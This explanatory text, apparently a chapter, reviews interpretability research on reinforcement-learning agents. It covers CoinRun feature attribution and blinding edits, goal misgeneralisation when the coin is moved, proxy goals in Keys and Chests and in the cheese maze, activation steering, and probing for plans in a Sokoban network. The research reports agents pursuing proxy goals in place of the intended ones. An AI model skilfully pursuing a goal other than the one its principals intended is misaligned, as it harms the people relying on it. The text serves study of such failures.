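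In 2020, the first group, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues, trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over a picture. It played for about 2 billion time steps. At each step it received one 64 × 64 pixel picture, with the agent's speed painted into a corner, and had no memory of earlier pictures. The actor chose among nine actions. Since the only reward was a fixed bonus for the coin, the critic's estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced a little for distance. The discount factor was 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counted about 90% as much as one within reach. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

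### Finding a coin feature

Hilton's team wanted to know which objects raised or lowered the critic's estimate. They worked with the activations of the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because the features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. For each activation a, they calculated an attribution with a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = a × (average rate at which the value changes with a, as the whole layer is scaled up from 0 to its actual activations)

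The average matters because increasing an activation further can stop having an effect once it is large enough. Suppose an activation adds 0.1 to the value per unit up to 2 units and nothing after that. If the activation is 4, the rate of change there is 0, so a simple gradient would give an attribution of 0. The average rate between 0 and 4 is 0.05, so the attribution is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, which is the amount the activation added. The attributions of all the activations in the layer add up to the critic's estimate minus its estimate with the whole layer set to zero.

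The layer's 32 channels, each of which detects its own pattern at any position, are too many to follow by eye. The researchers therefore used non-negative matrix factorisation to find a few combinations of channels that account for most of the attribution. Each combination was close to a single channel. To name a combination, they looked at the patches of game screen that activated it most strongly. With four combinations, they got one for coins, one for buzzsaws, one for enemies moving left, and one for the agent or enemies moving right.

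They then coloured each game frame by these attributions. Coins generally raised the critic's estimate and enemies lowered it. The display also helped explain particular mistakes. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted too far right to avoid it. In another frame, a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall raised the critic's estimate from 95% to 98%. The network had apparently mistaken the shape for a coin.

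Some attributions had the wrong sign. The researchers suggested that this happened because the network might divide credit oddly between things that always appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right answer in every training level, but they assign different values to the coin on its own.

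### Blinding the agent

Hilton's team tested their interpretation by editing the network. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the component of the activations along one feature's direction. This is the same subtraction used to test a linear probe, but built permanently into the network. They made one copy of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. For comparison, they also ran the original agent in a game with invisible buzzsaws.

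| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits caused the failures expected from the labels and few others. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, probably because enemies can change direction. This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers predicted a specific kind of failure and then counted it. It also concerns the agent's behaviour rather than the critic's estimate.

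Removing the buzzsaw feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It had about 39% of the effect of making them invisible, and repeating the procedure could raise this only to about 50% without harming other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

Both edits involved hazards rather than the coin. Blinding the agent to coins would also have been a poor test in ordinary levels, because an agent that just ran right would still have reached the coin.

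### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton's team found interpretable features only when they trained on many levels. In an agent trained on just 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features picked out irrelevant background objects. The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if, and only if, the training situations are varied enough at that level of abstraction. They reasoned that training does not push a network to learn a general feature, such as "buzzsaw", if memorised details work equally well.

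To check this, they trained two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features per agent without being shown how many levels the agent had trained on. The percentages below are averages, and the last column gives the range of the four ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
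| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is clear, but the ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers could partly guess the number of levels from how smooth the critic's estimates were. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, and they described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

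The obstacles changed across the 100,000 training levels, but the coin was always at the end, so no amount of ordinary training would have taught the agent to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then tested them on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. An earlier account of the same project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), describes a test of the model that Hilton's team had published. That agent also went to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into the coin.

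Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. The distinction matters for safety, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that falls into the lava. (They applied their formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed only in a small grid world.)

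The reward was always for the coin, so it was not at fault. As with policies R and C in the corridor, the coin was always at the end during training, and going right was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, and more randomisation helped further. If the share applied to the 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post read the graph as showing that misses fell to about a third, but also noted that the agents died or got stuck more often. So the training method could produce a coin-seeking agent, but it needed some levels in which running past the coin reduced the agent's reward.

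### The critic prefers the wall, and the actor runs through it

If the agent's goal was not the coin, its critic might show what the real goal was. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

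This seems to conflict with the finding by Hilton's team that the coin received positive credit for the critic's value estimate. The conflict may arise only because the networks were different, but both results could also hold for a single network. Suppose the critic adds 1 for a coin and 1 for an end wall but never goes above 1. With both in view, integrated gradients gives each a credit of 0.5, because each raises the value only over the first half of the path from a baseline with neither feature to the full input. Yet removing the coin changes nothing, since the wall alone keeps the value at 1. An attribution can therefore divide credit between two features even when either would be sufficient.

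The critic assigned higher value to the end of the level, which suggested that the agent might be heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Instead, the agent ran through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, even though the critic gave its highest estimate just before the agent passed through. The actor behaved as if its goal was to move right, while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall. They describe the actor as having learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

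The two outputs can disagree like this, even though they are trained together on one shared network, because they have different tasks. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only has to distinguish good parts from defective ones, and it can ignore differences between production lines. A critic also has to estimate how much reward is still to come. When the researchers gave the actor and critic separate networks in Procgen, a set of games that includes CoinRun, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than shared features did, while the actor's carried 20% less.

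In CoinRun, the actor could do well in training by moving right whenever that was safe. The critic had to estimate how close the agent was to the end of the level, and a tall wall is a good sign that the end is near, so neither needed to respond specifically to the coin.

The permeable wall rules out the idea that the actor was seeking the wall, but it does not show that moving right was a goal in any rich sense. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the actor never had a chance to learn to stop. It may simply have had a strong habit of pressing right and good reflexes for obstacles. The agent would run through the wall whether moving right was a goal or a habit.

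### What the moved coin refutes

Hilton's team showed that the network detected buzzsaws and enemies, and that removing those features made it run into them. The moved coin does not show that these findings were wrong. The team's statement about the coin concerned the critic, in levels like the training ones, and they did not claim to have shown that the policy sought coins. Hilton commented on jbkjr and Langosco's post that there was "no doubt" the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

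The experiment refutes the natural inference from "the network detects coins and predicts more reward when they are present" to "the agent is trying to get the coin". This inference extends a finding about the critic to the actor, and from levels where the coin is beside the wall to levels where it isn't. Even a perfect account of the critic in ordinary levels could not have supported it. In the terms used for the corridor, the coin's position was not a reason for most of the agent's moves, because most of them stayed the same when the coin was moved.

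jbkjr and Langosco also looked at what happened inside the published model when the coin moved. Using the tools from the original study, they found that the critic generally no longer gave the coin positive attribution. In ordinary levels, a single feature had clearly picked out coins. When they repeated the analysis with randomly placed coins, several features contained coins, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, and suggested that the network's way of detecting coins depended on context.

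Hilton's comment gave good reasons for caution about that analysis:

- There are two slightly different versions of CoinRun. The model had trained on one, and the test levels came from the other, so more had changed than the coin's position.
- The follow-up used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their attribution. The original coin feature might still have affected the critic, but too weakly for the procedure to select it. Choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring them in altered ones would have separated these possibilities.
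- A drop in attribution could mean that the coin feature was less active, or that it was equally active but mattered less to the critic.
- The example patches show only the most extreme cases, so a feature that gives coins a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples.

The finding that the agent ran past the coin still holds, but the reason is uncertain. The network may no longer have recognised a coin in an unusual place, or it may have recognised the coin and not acted on it. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by increasing the coin feature's activation as the agent passed a coin and seeing whether it turned back.

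### Was the agent wholly indifferent to the coin?

An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so collecting a few coins doesn't show that it is seeking them. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when they had never seen a misplaced coin in training. In gradient maps of the critic, the end wall had at least as much weight as the coin, but Langosco and colleagues warned that the coin might still matter somewhat.

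In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on 50,000 levels. Their agent, trained in the standard way, got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that kept moving right with random jumps got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the gap of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive, which is plausible because the simple program wasn't designed to dodge anything. The comparison with an invisible coin is better in principle because it tests the effect of the coin rather than the agent's skill. Together, these results fit an agent that is slightly attracted to coins, or one whose jumps change a little when a coin is in view, but not an agent whose main aim is the coin.

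Some evidence also points the other way. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert (an agent trained with randomly placed coins) whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. The agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the wrong place, where one might expect it to be uncertain. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to be useful.

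This example shows the limits of action probabilities. The policy was confident while doing the wrong thing, and its entropy rose only when the level failed to end as usual.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a helper program to decide when to call the expert. When given the game screen, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When given only the activations from the agent's second-to-last layer, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and tended to call near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

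That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The helper program learned whatever earned reward, and calling near ledges worked well, so it may have gained little from detecting coins in the activations. A linear probe for the coin would be a more direct test. The experiment also covered only a late layer, but Hilton's team found the coin feature in a much earlier one. A network could detect the coin in an early layer and lose that information before choosing an action.

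### Other games, other proxies

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other agents, including one that kept going to the corner of a maze where its cheese had always been. In another maze game, Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When the researchers put in twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This is a trained example of how an agent in a maze with a locked door might seek keys for their own sake.

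Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, broadened the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They define a goal as any task that the system's behaviour can be seen as performing well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new situation, since otherwise it simply lacks the ability. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing reward. In another example, which involved no reinforcement learning, a language model had seen ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns in order to evaluate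 an expression. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

An agent can also misgeneralise when its training rewards distinguish the two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the short training episodes, so collecting shields was useful. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but favouring shields had worked well enough in training.

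A network may fail to learn the right concept even when it trains on the reward directly. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from pairs of successive frames. They predicted it well on ordinary test data, but linear probes could not accurately recover the distance between the agent and the coin, and the networks predicted high rewards for random pixels. Filan could also edit frames by hand so that the networks predicted no reward when the agent reached the coin. An agent motivated by such a network could therefore go wrong in new situations, even though the network's training data contained the true reward.

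### Predicting and preventing the wrong goal

Varying the training levels can prevent the problem, but only if someone thinks of the right variation. Armstrong and colleagues tried to have a program generate alternative rewards. Their agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins without receiving any reward, and the program compared frames from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded frames from training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at a typical picture for each. After further training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42%. Both results improve on 59.13%, though the better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

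*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective to minimise worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best return an agent could have got and the return it got. This objective puts weight on rare levels where a proxy goal does badly. The researchers also checked that agents with low returns were pursuing a proxy and had not become incompetent. In Keys and Chests, for example, no test level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many.

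Another approach is to use a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy for a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had not learned the general task. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they expected. After training on randomised grids, the agent solved them with a tree that was still readable. The researchers worked in the right order, using the tree to predict the agent's behaviour before testing it. But getting stuck looks more like a failure of capability than what the CoinRun agent did, which was to run competently to the wrong place. A network that plays from pixels also has no such tree to read.

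Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent's training history can be used to predict its goals in new situations. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then gave some agents a second stage of training with a different object. Finally, they tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

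The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required this. The researchers gave each object a score and assumed that the probabilities of choosing each object in a pair are the softmax of their two scores, so an object that scores 1 higher than the other is chosen with a probability of about 0.73. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

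The scores depended on the whole training history. Agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and they still valued features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. The order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

By contrast, the agents of Langosco and colleagues preferred colour to shape. After training to reach a yellow line, they chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The objects and networks differed between the two experiments, so neither result gives a general rule about what agents will pick up.

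Brown and Young then built a simple model of how a few hidden quantities that represent what an agent values change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. A similar model for CoinRun might have been used to predict that the agent would favour the end of the level over the coin, without anyone examining the network's internals. It would not show how the network represents either, so it could not guide an edit like the one that blinded an agent to buzzsaws.

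## A maze-solving network with more than one goal

The maze agent that kept going to the top right corner had been trained with the cheese always in that square. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks in all, enlarging the region where the cheese could be placed from that single square to 15 × 15 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network trained with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agent, drawn as a mouse, went to the cheese in some mazes, to the top right corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

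Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) point out in an earlier blog post about the same project that CoinRun agents could earn full reward just by running right, whereas this mouse still had to find the cheese after reaching the corner. Training therefore gave the network some response to the cheese itself as well as a tendency to head for the corner.

### Choices at the fork

The mazes have no loops, so each square has only one direct route to it. The decision square is where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

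They then tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. Three measurements proved reliable:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. On mazes not used in the fitting, the predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". No method could have reached 100%, because the mouse picks its actions at random according to its probabilities. If it turns towards the cheese 70% of the time at a fork, even someone who knows that number will be wrong in about three runs out of ten.

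The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, but by less than one percentage point without either of the others. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the mouse detoured four squares for cheese near the corner but did not detour two squares for cheese further from it. An agent that weighed a fixed value for cheese against only the length of the walk would not behave this way.

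The evidence for the third measurement is weaker, because that measurement is closely correlated with the number of steps (0.886) and did not improve some of the predictions in a second batch of mazes.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that context determines which one prevails. The cheese attracts the mouse most in situations that resemble training, when cheese, corner and mouse are close together. In all 13 networks trained with regions of 3 × 3 or larger, more steps to the cheese and a greater distance from cheese to corner made success less likely. The two networks trained with smaller regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares.

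This is good evidence that the choice depends on the maze, but it only describes behaviour. The explanations "two goals, one of which wins" and "one rule: head for the corner unless there is cheese nearby" could give the same predictions. The regression also predicts whether the mouse arrived, and a long route gives it more chances to wander off even if it is just as likely to set out.

One test avoids that last problem. The researchers edited a maze to lengthen the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The policy became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, so the length of the route was a reason for its choice in that maze. To find out how the network uses such information, the researchers had to examine the network's internals.

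### Swapping activations between mazes

The network passes a 64 × 64 pixel picture through 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese. The team visually identified ten more channels whose pattern moved with the cheese.

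A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the mouse, and it can carry other information as well. To check both possibilities, Mini and colleagues used activation resampling:

1. Run the network on maze A with the mouse at the decision square, and note the most probable action.
2. Generate maze B, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same place. Run the network on it and save the values of the 11 channels.
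3. Run the network on maze A again, but overwrite those 11 channels with the values from maze B. Leave the other 117 channels alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the most probable action has changed.
5. Repeat with a maze whose cheese is somewhere else.

If the 11 channels only convey where the cheese is, the values from maze B should make no difference, because the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Values from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

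Across 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. An unchanged action in the other 60% can still be consistent with the hypothesis, because the old and new locations may lie in the same direction from the fork and the mouse often ignores distant cheese. But the 11% counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since it suggests that the channels also carry some information about the rest of the maze.

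A second measurement was less impressive. For 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

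As predicted, only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But they also had more effect than the random channels when the cheese had not moved, although they should have had none in that case. Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels they picked have a large influence on the action in general. They add that an average can hide a few decisive changes among many trivial ones. This seems right, because there is little to decide in a corridor with one way forward.

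### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If the later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false location into it should send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues chose a target square, found the matching position in the channel's grid, and set that one activation to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged and let the later layers compute the action as usual. The mouse often walked to the target and ignored the real cheese.

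The edit did not always work. The researchers had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on a single maze. Targets in the upper right were easy to reach, but those far from the route between the starting square and the top right corner were much harder. In a comment on the blog post, one of the team guessed that editing all 11 channels would succeed about half the time for the top left of the largest mazes and about 14% of the time for the bottom right. Changing the destination this way doesn't show whether the later layers plan a route, which researchers have studied more directly in the game Sokoban.

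To measure the effect over whole mazes, the researchers needed a score that would not fall just because a target was further away. They used the normalised path probability, which is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route:

normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the correct first step, p₂ that of the correct second step, and so on. Suppose a target is three steps away and the last step leaves the way to the corner. With invented numbers, an edit might have this effect:

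| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Normalised path probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.42 |
| After the edit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The product is the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target, and its cube root is the score. Here the score is 0.71, but the mouse walks straight to the target only 36% of the time. With the same score on a 20-step route, it would do so only about once in a thousand attempts, though it could still arrive after a wrong turn or two.

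In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a 20-step route, the higher score makes a direct walk about four times as likely.

Here the action probabilities are used to measure the effect of an edit, whereas in the corridor the question was what goal to infer from the number 0.647. The evidence about the mechanism comes from the edit, and the probabilities measure its effect better than watching the mouse would, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 at one fork might not show up in a single run.

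### What the edits missed

Placing real cheese on the target square steered the mouse better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, and it resembles the CoinRun agent that could still avoid some buzzsaws after researchers had removed its buzzsaw feature. But real cheese produces a pattern of values across each channel, whereas the researchers changed only one value per channel, so poor imitation of cheese may explain part of the shortfall. Copying all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square, and scoring the result the same way, would help to separate the two explanations.

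They also changed the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with and without its cheese, with the mouse at the starting square, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the effect was not just due to damage.

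However, adding the vector did not make the mouse more attracted to cheese. According to the team, subtracting the vector removes the network's ability to detect cheese at one location, while adding it only repeats what the network has already detected. Two other results fit this explanation. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, though not all, the edited agent behaved exactly as if there were no cheese.

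This raises the question of whether the researchers had found a goal. A commenter on the blog post asked why they called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. One of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that normally contains cheese, and that any motivation must consist of parts that are not motivations. Another reply was that the different channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they did more than record a location.

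The commenter's reading seems to fit the main experiments at least as well. A false belief about where the cheese is can redirect someone without changing how much they like cheese. The resampling and the single-activation edit show that the location stored in these channels affects the mouse's route. Finding something more like a preference would require an edit that changed how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse without changing where the network locates it.

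Mini and colleagues made a vector for the top right corner by opening a path to a higher square there and taking the difference in the network's activations with and without the path. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding it also worked while the cheese vector was being subtracted, which suggests that the tendencies to seek the corner and the cheese are at least partly separate.

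### Later studies of the maze networks

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was far more active when the way was up. In mazes like the training ones, high total activation in this channel almost always meant that the cheese was upwards. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was high, but the cheese usually lay in another direction.

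Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is good evidence that the channel makes the mouse go up, but weaker evidence that it causes the wrong goal, because almost anything that discourages upward steps should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

The author guesses that the network first learned to go to the corner, then to the cheese, and never fully lost the earlier tendency. This guess is more plausible because Brown and Young found that goals from a first stage of training can survive a second. However, Brown and Young changed the goal between stages, and Langosco and colleagues did not.

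Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, returned to heat maps and action probabilities. With no cheese in the maze, one of these networks chose up with a probability above 80%. This could have been a habit of pressing "up", so they built a maze where the way to the corner began with a step left, and the network chose left with a probability of 96%. One maze is limited evidence, but the result counts against a simple habit of pressing one direction, which nobody could rule out for the CoinRun agent.

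In another maze, the heat map was bright around the cheese, but the mouse walked the opposite way. Trim and Grayston placed the mouse in the corner to test whether it was stopping there on its way to the cheese. From there, its probability of moving towards the cheese was below 10%. The bright patch showed that the cheese affected the network's output, but not that it attracted the mouse.

*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024), which used mazes without inner walls, shows most clearly that the network can detect cheese without acting on it. Linear probes on almost every layer could detect whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse stood. In the layer that Mini and colleagues had studied, a single activation was enough. But adding cheese changed the mouse's direction only when the mouse was close to it, and the cheese's effect on the later layers faded once the mouse was about four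 squares away diagonally.

In the same study, when the maze had neither walls nor cheese, the mouse headed for the top right if it was near an edge or another corner, but showed no clear direction in the middle. This complicates the idea of a corner goal. However, the network had never trained on such open mazes, so the behaviour may reveal more about how it responds to unfamiliar inputs than about its goals.

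### A network with four targets

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* suggests that not every network stores its target as neatly as channel 55 seems to, so finding a policy's goals is not always easy. It summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town on a smaller network that plays Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks, and takes a gem.

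The researcher placed all four objects in a maze without locks, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. It still took the blue key first 93% of the time. The first layer had separate channels for some of the objects, but in later convolutional layers the same channels responded to all four, to different degrees. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time. Steering with vectors like those of Mini and colleagues worked much less well.

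The proposed explanation is that activations rise in a normal game as the agent collects each object, so adding a constant imitates a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time. The researcher also had to try many values to find the ones that worked, and many edits to single channels needed values more extreme than almost any in normal play. A more natural test was to set the activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. The agent then always went to an unedited region.

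Each of these edits began with a researcher's guess about where the network stores its target. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) starts from the desired behaviour instead. In a small grid world with two routes to the goal, a policy is trained only to reach the goal. The method then uses a gradient update to find changes to the activations that would make the policy favour one route. This may be more practical for controlling a policy whose channels are hard to interpret, but a successful edit would not by itself show that the policy preferred either route beforehand.

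## Sokoban: finding a plan inside the network

The edits to channel 55 did not show whether the maze network plans a route in advance or chooses each step as it comes. Choosing step by step can work quite well in a maze, because the mouse can always walk back out of a dead end. In the puzzle game Sokoban, however, one wrong step can make the level unsolvable.

The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and a push that looks helpful can make the level unsolvable.

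Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network that had learned to play Sokoban. The network was model-free, meaning it had no explicit model of the game in which to try out continuations before choosing a move, as some game-playing systems do. Training rewarded it only for putting boxes on targets and solving levels, with a small penalty per step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

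### A network that does better if it waits

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. The version that Bush and colleagues studied has three layers with memory. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is an 8 × 8 grid, the same size as the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves.

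A DRC agent that stands still for one move gets three more ticks of computation. These agents solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few moves at the start, called thinking steps. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the obvious first push, onto a target right beside the box, blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

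We would expect this from an agent that plans, but it isn't proof of planning. The extra ticks might only allow time for information from distant squares to arrive, so that the network can apply a rule of thumb such as "don't block a corridor with a box". By Bush and colleagues' definition, a planning agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. To test for this, they probed the network for its future moves, tracked how those moves changed from tick to tick, and then altered them.

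### Reading future moves from the activations

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers took them from the rest of the recorded episode.

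The simplest probe is applied to one square at a time. It takes the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer's memory and computes a score for each of the five answers, using only 160 weights. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the raw observation, where the input is just what stands on the square.

Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it gives an answer with how many of the true cases it finds. Averaged over the five answers, where 1 is perfect, the results were:

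| What the probe sees | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Activations at one square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations at one square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw contents of one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw contents of a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The comparison matters because a probe can sometimes work out an answer itself from information that the network merely passes along. One square's raw contents are a weak baseline, since they include no information about the surroundings. The 3 × 3 patch is a stronger one, but it still does much worse than the activations at a single square. So the network itself had computed most of the answer and stored it at the position that matches the square.

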